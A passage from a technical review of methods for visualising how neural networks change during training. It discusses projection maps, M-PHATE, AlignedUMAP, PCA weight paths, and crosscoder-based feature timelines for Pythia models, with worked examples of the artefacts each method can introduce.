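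Users can also drag the class points to adjust the projection to a particular question. For a clothing classifier, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger put sandals, sneakers and ankle boots at the corners of a triangle. Most dots lay near the edges, which showed that the network usually confused only two of the three classes at a time. With pullovers, coats and shirts at the corners, dots also filled the middle because the network confused all three.

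The method works particularly well for output probabilities because their axes keep the same meaning. In a hidden layer, the axes can rotate during training, and a fixed projection will show that rotation as movement. One could apply Procrustes alignment to the full activation vectors before using a fixed projection.

### One graph for all epochs

*Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) presents M-PHATE, a method that puts every epoch into one map, with a dot for each hidden unit at each epoch. M-PHATE first records the unit's activations on a fixed sample of inputs, then rescales them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling removes changes that only affect the size of the activations.

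The method then builds a graph. Let $T_{\tau,i}$ be the rescaled activations of unit $i$ at epoch $\tau$. The strength of the link between two dots is

$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\big(-\|T_{\tau,i}-T_{\tau,j}\|^{\alpha}/\sigma^{\alpha}\big) & \text{same epoch, } \tau=\upsilon\\[2pt] \exp\!\big(-\|T_{\tau,i}-T_{\upsilon,i}\|^{2}/\epsilon^{2}\big) & \text{same unit, } i=j\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

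where $\sigma$, $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ set how quickly links weaken with distance. Units with similar activations have strong links within an epoch, and each unit has links to itself at other epochs. Finally, a program called PHATE considers random walks along these links and places two dots close together if walks from them tend to end in the same places.

Gigante and colleagues tested M-PHATE on a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs. They compared each dot's ten nearest neighbours on the map with its ten nearest in the original data. Among units at the same epoch, the overlap was 26% for M-PHATE and 5–9% for PHATE, diffusion maps, Isomap and t-SNE without the special graph. Choosing ten of the other 191 units at random would give about 5%, so the ordinary methods did little better than chance. About three in four neighbours on the M-PHATE map were still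 wrong.

For the same unit at different epochs, the overlap was 95%, close to the 96% for ordinary t-SNE. The map therefore shows a unit's path through training much more reliably than its position relative to other units at one epoch.

However, the path is only meaningful if the unit at a given address remains the same component. If neurons 3 and 7 exchange functions between two epochs, neuron 3's new activations will match neuron 7's old ones, but the graph has no direct link between those two dots. The map may therefore show two large moves without showing that the functions survived in different neurons. Detecting the exchange requires matching components by their behaviour.

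*Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Each dot represents one unit at one time-step of one epoch. The paper applies the method to a 20-unit network that classified the direction of monkeys' reaching movements from neural recordings. Among units at the same step, the overlap for the five nearest neighbours was 62%, compared with 29–44% for five standard methods and about 26% by chance.

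They also tested the map on simulated units with known dynamics. Six units went from settling at a point to circling in a steady loop that grew over time, while four kept settling at a point. The new method drew the later epochs as one loop, whereas the standard methods mostly showed the loop getting bigger. The new method is better if the shape of the motion matters, but it hides real growth that a reader interested in size would want to see. In another test, two groups had the same underlying motion, but one group's coordinates were smoothly distorted. The map separated the groups, so a gap between two groups on such a map may come from the coordinates alone.

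### A penalty on movement

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroMapper*, present a browser tool that shows how the blocks of an image classifier process up to 10,000 photographs during training. Each dot is an input. The tool uses AlignedUMAP, which fits the maps of all epochs together and penalises movement between neighbouring epochs. In outline, it minimises

$$\sum_t \text{UMAP loss}_t+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i\big\|y_i^{\,t+1}-y_i^{\,t}\big\|^2$$

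where $y_i^t$ is the position of input $i$ at epoch $t$. If two arrangements fit the data equally well, the penalty picks the one that looks more like the neighbouring epochs, which removes arbitrary rotations and swaps. But it also opposes movement when the data really have changed.

A simplified case with one dot on a line shows the effect. The best position for the data alone is 0 up to epoch 13 and 10 from epoch 14 onwards. The map minimises the squared distance from that position plus the penalty, with $\lambda=2$. In a long training run, the dot's positions around the change are:

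| Epoch | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best position for the data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Position on the map | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

The largest step on the map is about 3.3 instead of 10, so a sudden change looks gradual. The dot also starts moving before the change, because the method fits all epochs together and later positions affect earlier ones. Sudden learning, like that of the digit 1, could therefore look slow on such a map. Refitting the map with a smaller $\lambda$ is a useful check, because a real jump should get sharper.

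Zhou and colleagues use the tool to compare a well-fitted classifier with an overfitted one, in which photographs of a single class split into several clumps. They interpret this split as the model distinguishing too finely within the class. That may be right, but UMAP can also produce misleading clumps if it considers too few neighbours. If their interpretation is right, the split should persist when the number of neighbours changes.

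### A learned projection with four requirements

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *DeepVisualInsight*, train a small neural network to make the map. One part of it, the encoder, turns a 512-number activation vector into a position on the plane, and the decoder turns a position back into a vector. They set four requirements:

1. An input's nearest neighbours on the map should be its nearest neighbours in the original space.
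2. It should also keep the same nearest points on the classifier's decision boundary, where the two highest class scores are almost equal.
3. Decoding a position should give back something close to the original vector.
4. Inputs whose neighbours hardly change between epochs should hardly move on the map.

The third requirement lets the program colour the background. The program decodes every position on the plane into a vector, runs the classifier on that vector, and colours the position by the predicted class. The coloured regions can therefore include positions whose vectors no real input produces.

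For the fourth requirement, Yang and colleagues measure the proportion of neighbours that an input keeps between two epochs and correlate it with how far the input's dot moves. The correlation should be strongly negative. During training, they encourage this with a penalty on changes to the weights of the encoder and decoder:

$$\text{temporal loss}=\Big(\text{average proportion of neighbours kept}\Big)\times\|W_t-W_{t-1}\|^2$$

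Unlike AlignedUMAP, this penalty limits changes to the projection rather than to the dots' positions, so an input's dot can still move if its activations change. The penalty also weakens when many neighbours change, but it uses an average over all inputs. If one class in ten loses all its neighbours and the others keep theirs, the penalty falls by only 10%. The projection then changes little and may represent the changed class badly.

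The correlations on training images were −0.46 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, −0.61 for handwritten digits and −0.63 for clothing. A version of UMAP that started each epoch's map from the previous one gave −0.45, −0.58 and −0.62, so the extra complexity made only a small difference on this measure. The CIFAR-10 correlation means that changes in neighbours account for only about a fifth of the variation in movement, so a single dot's move is weak evidence that the network now treats that input differently.

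The movement of many dots can still be informative. When Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the correctly labelled images soon moved into the region for their class. The mislabelled images tended to stay in the region for their original class until late in training, when some moved to the region for their wrong label. This fits the idea that the network learns the general pattern first and memorises exceptions later.

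### Maps of tokens in "Embryology of a Language Model"

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) maps a transformer language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP blocks. Each dot on the maps is a token in its context, with 16 coordinates, one for each head. The coordinates are susceptibilities, which describe how a head affects the prediction of that token, rather than activations.

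To estimate a susceptibility, one makes many small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the model's loss low. The calculation then asks whether changes to the head that hurt the model overall hurt this token even more. For head $C$ and token $y$ in context $x$,

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\,\Delta L_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\,\big]$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in average loss from changing only that head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token and $L$ is the average loss. As a simplified example, three changes to a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.11 and 0.22. The token suffers more than average whenever the head gets worse, so the covariance is positive (about 0.0007) and the susceptibility is negative. The head probably helps to predict that token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the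 token less likely, perhaps by favouring a different one. Wang and colleagues call the two cases expression and suppression.

The UMAP maps use 260,000 tokens sampled from 13 collections of text and show the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. They have a long, thin shape, called a "rainbow serpent", and are coloured by type of token, such as numbers, word endings and spaces. The shape is not very surprising, because almost all the variation was along one line. The first principal component accounted for 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end. That line runs roughly from tokens that most heads help to predict to tokens that most heads suppress.

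The more interesting changes happened across the body. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text, as in "the cat … the cat", and induction heads help predict the second "cat". At step 9,000, tokens in induction patterns did not form a separate layer. By step 17,500, they lay along one side, and the body had become thicker. Among these tokens, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, which confirms the thickening without relying on UMAP. That component also gives large weights to the heads already known to take part in induction.

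Earlier studies had shown when this model's induction heads form, and Wang and colleagues chose their checkpoints to match those stages. The result is therefore good evidence that the maps can show a known change, but not that they would have revealed it without that prior knowledge.

The second structure, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin", was new. By step 9,000, a group of space and newline tokens had separated from the body, and it later rejoined to form the fin. Tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, in some cases hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they can't fully explain how. They also note that the way their tokeniser splits text probably made the fin more prominent.

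They varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. Changing how tightly UMAP packs the dots made little difference. A plot of the first three principal components showed the induction tokens separating, but not the fin. Those components contain 98.4% of the variance, so whatever separates the fin is probably in the remaining 1.6%.

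This could mean that UMAP exaggerated something minor, but average susceptibilities, calculated directly for each head, also change as the number of preceding spaces increases. The dependence on spaces is therefore real, though the size of the fin on the map doesn't show how important that dependence is to the model.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on models trained with three other seeds. All four models had a fin and a similar arrangement of token types, even though different heads performed induction. The tokens broke away from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4, so the fin seems to be more general than the way it formed.

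The paper describes no step that aligns the maps of different checkpoints. An arrow on each map marks the direction from tail to head, so readers can compare the overall arrangement, but how far a particular token moves between maps is not very informative. The main findings rest on which tokens are close together within each map and on measurements made without UMAP, rather than on these movements.

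### Paths of weights

A dot can also stand for the whole network at one moment. To plot a path through training, researchers put all the weights at each checkpoint into one long vector, apply PCA to the vectors and join the resulting dots in order. These paths are often smooth curves, but a bend may not mark a turning point in learning.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk produces the same kind of curve. In a random walk, every step is independent of the others, so nothing is learned. If the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, the share of variance along component $k$ and the position along it after $t$ of $n$ steps are

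$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},\qquad z_k(t)\;\propto\;\frac1k\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\Big)$$

The first component therefore accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. Up to a common scale, the path on the first two components is the U-shaped parabola $y=x^2-\tfrac12$, which starts at (1, 0.5), passes through (0, −0.5) halfway and ends at (−1, 0.5).

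This happens because random steps in a very large space are almost at right angles to one another, so the distance between the walk's positions at two moments grows steadily with the time between them. The first component therefore captures the largest difference in the data, which is between the beginning and the end, and the second captures the next largest, between the middle and the two ends. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formulas very closely.

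Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, over 150,000 training steps. The path of its weights strongly resembled a random walk, but the first principal component explained more of the variance than the 61% expected of a random walk, especially near the end. This suggests that the weights were also drifting in a consistent direction. A share above 61% is therefore better evidence of directed movement than a smooth curve.

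The formulas also suggest a simple test for a bend. Part of a random walk is itself a random walk, so applying PCA to only the second half of the checkpoints gives a new U with its lowest point in the middle of that half. If a training run's apparent turning point moves in the same way when different checkpoints are selected, it is probably an artefact. The same problem could affect PCA paths of other long vectors that change a little at every checkpoint, such as a layer's average activation.

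A quantity measured separately at each checkpoint is a safer basis for grouping checkpoints into phases. Wang and colleagues took their stages from a 2025 paper by Hoogland and colleagues, who used the local learning coefficient. Roughly, this coefficient is higher when the weights have less freedom to change without raising the loss. The points where its curve levels off or turns divide the small transformer's training into five stages. The model learns common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer patterns in the second. Heads that look at the previous token begin to form in the third, and induction heads in the fourth.

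The choice of checkpoints can move a bend in a PCA path but not these boundaries. However, a boundary doesn't show what changed, and Hoogland and colleagues did not determine the main development in the fifth stage, for example. The boundaries also differ slightly between seeds. Wang and colleagues used the same four training steps for every seed, so some differences between their maps may come from comparing models at slightly different points in development.

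## Timelines of features across training checkpoints

A timeline follows individual features through training, whereas the maps in the previous section show thousands of dots at a handful of moments. Training runs along the horizontal axis, and the height of each line shows how strongly the network represents one feature at each checkpoint. Readers use timelines to see when a feature forms, how long it lasts and whether it fades. Drawing each line requires identifying the same feature at every checkpoint, which researchers usually do in one of three ways.

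### Three ways to build a timeline

The method that takes the least compute is to train one dictionary on the final checkpoint and apply it to the earlier ones. That dictionary contains only features that exist at the end of training, so the timeline omits any that formed early and then disappeared. If a feature's direction changed during training, the feature will also seem absent at first, because the dictionary represents it only by its final direction.

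Another way is to train a separate dictionary at every checkpoint and then match the features across checkpoints, typically with the Hungarian algorithm. The timeline can then show features disappearing as well as appearing, but some of these changes come from the seed differences described earlier rather than from the network.

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on all the checkpoints at once. Feature 212 is then the same dictionary entry throughout.

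He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, tried all three designs on the readout of Pythia-160M. The readout, or unembedding, is the matrix after the last layer. A token's logit is the dot product of its row in that matrix with the final residual stream. The dictionaries rebuild these rows at 32 checkpoints, so they need only the saved weights and no text. With 8,192 features per dictionary, the results were:

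| Design | Variance explained | Features active per row |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint's dictionary | 0.79 at the final checkpoint, poor at early ones | 1,088 |
| 32 separate dictionaries | 0.73–0.82 | 925–1,150 |
| One crosscoder | 0.78 overall | 204 |

The crosscoder explains about as much as the separate dictionaries while using roughly a fifth as many active features. It has 403 million parameters, about the same as the 32 separate dictionaries combined. However, it trained for 300 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the separate dictionaries. The comparison covers only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't show whether matching features across the separate dictionaries would have given a different timeline.

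The crosscoder's advantage seems to be smaller on activations. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders and separate SAEs with identical settings and found them comparable in reconstruction and sparsity. The main reason to use a crosscoder is therefore the shared numbering.

### How a crosscoder works

One can derive a crosscoder from the ordinary sparse autoencoder of the first section. Running the same text through $T$ checkpoints gives $T$ activation vectors for each token, $x^1,\dots,x^T$. Join them end to end into one long vector and train an SAE on it. The encoder's dot product with the long vector is a sum of one dot product per checkpoint. Each decoder direction is also a long vector, which one can cut into $T$ pieces, and the squared error is the sum of the errors at the separate checkpoints. This gives

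$$f_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{t} e_i^t\cdot x^t+c_i\Big),\qquad \hat x^t=b^t+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^t$$

$$\text{loss}=\sum_t\|x^t-\hat x^t\|^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i^t\|$$

The code $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on this token, and all the checkpoints share it. The decoder direction $d_i^t$ is different at each checkpoint.

An ordinary SAE fixes every decoder direction at length one so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions. A crosscoder leaves the lengths free because they show how features change over training, so it penalises the code multiplied by the length instead.

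Researchers plot the decoder norm, the length $\|d_i^t\|$, as a measure of the feature's presence. If the activations at a checkpoint contain nothing that corresponds to feature $i$, a decoder of any nonzero length adds error and increases the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero. If the feature is present, a longer decoder reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

Suppose one feature has these decoders at three checkpoints, and its code on some token is 2:

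| | step 1,000 | step 10,000 | step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0, 1) |
| Decoder norm | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contribution to the activation | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The timeline rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. It doesn't show that the feature also changed direction between the second and third checkpoints, where the cosine between the decoders is 0.8. A second line for direction would show this.

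Doubling all the codes and halving all the decoders would leave every contribution unchanged but give norms of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Only the shape of the line is meaningful, and researchers usually divide each line by its maximum. Two features that both reach 1 on such a plot may differ greatly in strength.

A basic crosscoder can't show one feature narrowing from numbers to dates, as the component in the earlier example did, because each feature has the same code on a given token at both checkpoints. It has to use a "numbers" feature that fades and a "dates" feature that grows, so a gradual change in function looks like one feature disappearing and another appearing. Ge and He use a gate that switches a feature off for a token when the code multiplied by the norm is below a threshold. The set of active tokens can then grow or shrink with the norm, but a feature still can't drop the tokens with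 the largest codes and keep the others.

### Scales that distort a timeline

Decoder norms also follow the size of the activations. Stecher and colleagues report that the average length of the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M fell from 53 at step 10,000 to 24.5 at step 143,000. A feature that kept a constant share of the activation would lose more than half its norm, so its line would appear to decline slowly. He and colleagues avoid this by centring the rows and scaling them to the same average size at every checkpoint before fitting the dictionary.

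The spacing of the checkpoints can also mislead readers. Ge and He both use 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. If a plot spaces them evenly, the first 1,000 steps take up about a third of the axis, although they are only 0.7% of training.

Statistics that count checkpoints have the same distortion. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3, and report that most features that form during training last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and never fades is present at 21 of 32 checkpoints, or 66%. One that forms at step 14,000 and never fades lasts for 90% of training but is present at only 38% of checkpoints. That is about the same share of checkpoints as for a feature that exists from the start and vanishes after step 512, less than half a percent of the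 way through training.

### When features form

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features and 800 million tokens of text. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some already existed in the randomly initialised network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually decayed. Many of the others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some formed abruptly and others slowly.

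Directions changed at about the same time. For most features, the decoder vector before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to the one after it, and later rotation was slower. This is a serious problem for the method that applies the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints, because even a feature that existed throughout training would be nearly undetectable before step 1,000.

Before then, the model seems to learn mainly how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with the true frequencies and found that the mismatch fell quickly to a low level early in training. Over the same period, the loss approached the lowest value that these frequencies alone allow. They propose that training moves from a statistical phase to a feature-learning phase.

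Simple features tended to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features for induction patterns and features that depend on the wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads rely on heads that look at the previous token.

The evidence for a general link between complexity and timing is weaker. A language model rated the complexity of 100 random features from their top examples, and the ratings correlated with the time of the peak at 0.31. Timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity. Labels based on top examples also have the problems described earlier.

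To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues used pairs of inputs such as "The teachers near the desk" and the same prompt with a singular subject. The metric $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They estimate a feature's effect at checkpoint $t$ as

$$\text{attr}_i^t=\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\big]\;\frac{\partial m^t}{\partial f_i}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered input. In practice they average the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

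In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns began to contribute before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training, so a stable ability can depend on a changing set of features. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the task at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. These tests are better evidence than gradients alone that the features matter, although the tasks were simple.

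### Relative indirect effect

A feature can have a large decoder norm and no effect on a task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore plot effects as well as norms. They first estimate the indirect effect of each feature at each checkpoint, which is how much zero ablation of the feature would harm the model's preference for the right answer. They then divide the absolute value by the sum over the checkpoints:

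$$\text{RelIE}_i^{\,t}=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^t|}{\sum_s|\text{IE}_i^s|}$$

The shares add up to one. In the worked example, suppose only the second coordinate of the activation affects the model's preference, which changes by 0.5 per unit of that coordinate at step 10,000 and by 0.1 per unit at step 100,000. The feature contributes 0.8 and 2 to that coordinate, so its effects are 0.4 and 0.2. The decoder norm doubles between the two checkpoints, but the relative effect falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

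Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each. They chose two or three checkpoints at a time around jumps in accuracy and changes in the activations. For Pythia-1B, one set consisted of checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. The task was subject–verb agreement. Here are some of the features they list, with their relative effects:

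| Feature | Responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | the fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 4897 | the fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 10523 | plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 6746 | nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3852 | the fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

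Feature 1067 had its largest effect at the first checkpoint, and by the end its effect was less than a third as large. (Its shares add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The shares don't show how large the effects were, so feature 1067 may have mattered more at the end than feature 6746 did. They also omit the sign of each effect, so effects of +0.4, −0.4 and +0.2 give shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, even though the feature harmed performance at the second checkpoint.

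Bayazit and colleagues conclude that more abstract features gradually replace detectors of particular tokens. In the multilingual model BLOOM, more universal features likewise replace features for one language. The first four rows fit the first conclusion well. The other two are less clear, since a preposition detector is not obviously more abstract than a detector of plural nouns for people, and the "man" detector still has 0.46 of its effect at the end. The conclusion is plausible as a tendency, but it rests on descriptions of the features with the largest effects, and we can't tell from three checkpoints when a feature formed between 4 and 286 billion tokens.

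The early values are also confounded, because a middle-layer feature can affect the answer only through the rest of the network, including the readout, which is still learning too. He and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden states) classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's own answers were still at chance. Pythia-1B showed the same kind of gap.

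Step 512 is close to the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens, so an abstract feature with a relative effect near zero there may already exist in a form that later parts of the network can't yet use. If token detectors are easier to use, this delay would exaggerate the shift towards abstraction. A timeline of relative effects should come with a timeline of norms, and preferably a probe for the same task.

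### Fifty persistent features

Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs instead of a crosscoder, one for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features across checkpoints by correlation. They count a feature as persistent if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after initialisation. They found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. They describe these features as a scaffold that forms early, accounts for much of the model's performance and organises later features.

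The main evidence that they matter comes from ablating whole groups across all layers at once. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, with 95% confidence intervals. "Broad" features have many narrower features nested within their firing patterns, and "narrow" ones have none.

| Group removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
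| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The paper emphasises a gap of about 91 times between persistent and narrow features in the smaller model. This ratio means very little because its denominator, the value for the narrow features, could easily be zero. A value of 0.10 is also within the interval and would reduce the gap to ninefold. The difference of 0.91 nats is a better summary and is clearly large.

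The comparison with broad features that did not persist is more relevant to the claim about history, since both groups are broad at the end of training. In Pythia-160M the two intervals overlap considerably. In Pythia-410M the difference is clear, but the persistent features are only about twice as important as the narrow ones, and the narrow ones are more important than the broad ones that did not persist. The results for the larger model therefore support a link between persistence and importance, but not a simple ranking from broad to narrow.

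The features also differ greatly in importance. Nineteen of the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M had unclear labels, and many of these responded to fragments of characters or encoding errors. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, although with a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which had clearer labels, raised it by 0.001 nats. A timeline of only those 32 would therefore leave out nearly all of the measured effect. The paper gives the replacement value for ablated features as zero in its methods but as the batch average in its results, and this choice can affect the size of the increase.

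The claim that the scaffold forms early has some support, as 73% of the persistent features in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were present by step 1,000. But the definition favours early features, because a persistent feature must be present at four or more of the six checkpoints, and a feature born after step 40,000 can't be. Stecher and colleagues note that a stricter definition strengthens the result, and that all 37 features present at all six checkpoints in Pythia-160M were born by step 1,000. But any feature present at all six must have been born by then, because the first checkpoint is step 1,000.

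Birth rates can mislead for a similar reason. The paper reports that births per step fell about fortyfold early in training. Suppose the network never changed, and every comparison between two SAEs produced 900 false births. The rate would still fall ninefold, from 0.9 per step between steps 0 and 1,000 to 0.1 per step between steps 1,000 and 10,000, only because the second interval is longer. The slowdown appears to be partly real, however, because the paper's count of births in Pythia-160M, weighted by the number of tokens on which the new features fire, fell from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second. That is about an eightfold fall before dividing by time.

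Alternatively, persistent features may be the ones that SAEs find most reliably. Each SAE was trained on at most about a quarter of a million activation vectors, far fewer than Paulo and Belrose used, and even their SAEs differed a lot between seeds. When Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds, the number of persistent features changed by at most 12%. In Pythia-410M, the gap between persistent features and broad features that did not persist appeared every time. This makes the overall result more credible, but it doesn't show that the same individual features persisted. Testing that would require the control mentioned earlier, in which two SAEs trained on one checkpoint are matched.

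What these features respond to stabilised before their directions did. To test how much the later change in direction matters, Stecher and colleagues gave the persistent features in the final model their decoder directions from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M, slightly more than removing the features did. The old directions therefore don't work in the final model. But the whole residual stream could have rotated after step 1,000, so this doesn't show that each feature's direction was refined individually.

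### How sparsity penalties create false births

A crosscoder can also make a feature look newer than it is. The penalty in the basic version charges for every bit of a feature's contribution, so it shrinks all contributions and removes weak ones completely. For a feature that is either on or off, let $s$ be its true contribution at some checkpoint and $c$ the crosscoder's version. Training minimises

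$$(s-c)^2+\lambda c,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad c=\max\big(0,\;s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

The table applies this to a feature that doubles in strength between successive checkpoints. Each row gives the values a figure would plot for the line, divided by the line's maximum.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength (0.05 to 0.8) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
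| Crosscoder, λ = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Crosscoder, λ = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |

The feature existed all along, but the timeline shows it first appearing at the third checkpoint, or at the fourth if the penalty is stronger. Ge and He use a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so strong features hardly shrink. But near zero it rises as steeply as the basic penalty, so weak features can still disappear.

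The basic penalty is also no lower when checkpoints share a feature than when each has its own. One feature with a code of 1 and a norm of 1 at two checkpoints has a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)$. Two features with the same code and norm, each present at only one of the checkpoints, have a total penalty of $\lambda+\lambda$, which is the same. The penalty used by Ge and colleagues has this tie too, because it adds a separate term for each checkpoint. They argue that splitting a shared feature would waste space in the dictionary, and report that it happens only rarely, among very active features. Their argument about space is good when space is short, but it is weaker for a very large dictionary.

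Splitting might explain why the effect of feature 3852 in Pythia-1B fell from 0.52 to 0.01 and then rose to 0.46 across three checkpoints. Another dictionary entry may have covered the same fragment at the middle checkpoint. Or the model may have stopped using its "man" detector for this task and started again. Searching for a feature that fires on the same tokens and has its largest norm at the middle checkpoint would help to decide between these explanations.

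A BatchTopK crosscoder addresses both problems by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of activations. It keeps a fixed number of the largest activations in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the contributions, so it doesn't shrink them. It also encourages sharing, because a shared feature uses one activation where two separate features would use two. With an existing crosscoder, one can hold the codes fixed and refit the decoders without a penalty, which would recover the true strengths at all five checkpoints in the example.

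These artefacts matter most when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* does (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). Most features are shared between the two models, so even a low error rate can produce many of the features that appear new. Real changes may also be too small for the crosscoder to represent. If fine-tuning adds a contribution of length 0.1, representing it removes at most 0.01 of squared error but adds about 0.03 to the sparsity penalty at λ = 0.3, so the total loss is lower when the crosscoder leaves it out. Delta-Crosscoder is a variant intended for such small fine-tuning changes.

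A null crosscoder estimates how many checkpoint-specific features appear when there are none to find. One way to build it is to take two real checkpoints and swap their activations at random for half the tokens. Neither position in the crosscoder then corresponds to a particular checkpoint, so any feature that seems specific to one position is an artefact. Using the same checkpoint twice is a weaker test. If both decoders start from the same values, as in the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues, they receive identical updates and never differ, so no feature can seem specific to one position.

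### Was the feature born, or did the dictionary start to fit?

Even without these artefacts, a norm that rises from zero directly shows only that the feature became useful for rebuilding the activations with this particular dictionary. For example, in He and colleagues' main dictionary for the readout of Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features were strong early and then decayed. When they fitted another dictionary to the same model's checkpoints from step 256 onwards, only 0.02% did. Cutting the first 256 steps from the original timelines still left 25.4% of features with this pattern, so the change came from refitting the dictionary.

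The sparsity setting mattered as much. For Pythia-160M, raising $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 1.8 increased the share of persistent features from 1.2% to 82.7%. Changing the seed moved the shares by only about one percentage point, so either number would have seemed reliable if the only check had been to repeat the fit with a new seed.

The timing of the overall change was much more robust. He and colleagues combined six measures, such as changes in norm and direction, into a score that showed when they peaked together. This peak fell between steps 512 and 1,600 for 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries, and in the adjacent period for the other. They tested whether this was a coincidence by shifting each measure in time independently and recalculating the score. The peak stood out clearly in the two smaller Pythia models (p = 0.005) and less clearly in Pythia-6.9B (p = 0.04). It did not stand out in OLMo-2-7B,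 which has a different design and training data (p = 0.12).

Measurements of the Pythia readouts made without a dictionary also showed the largest movement early, just before this period. In small models trained for this test, raising the learning rate of the readout alone moved the typical feature's peak earlier, from step 128 to 64 and then to 32. Each setting had only one run, but this shift is what one would expect if the timelines follow real learning. The evidence therefore supports an early reorganisation of the readout, but not a reliable count of the features that appear, disappear or persist.

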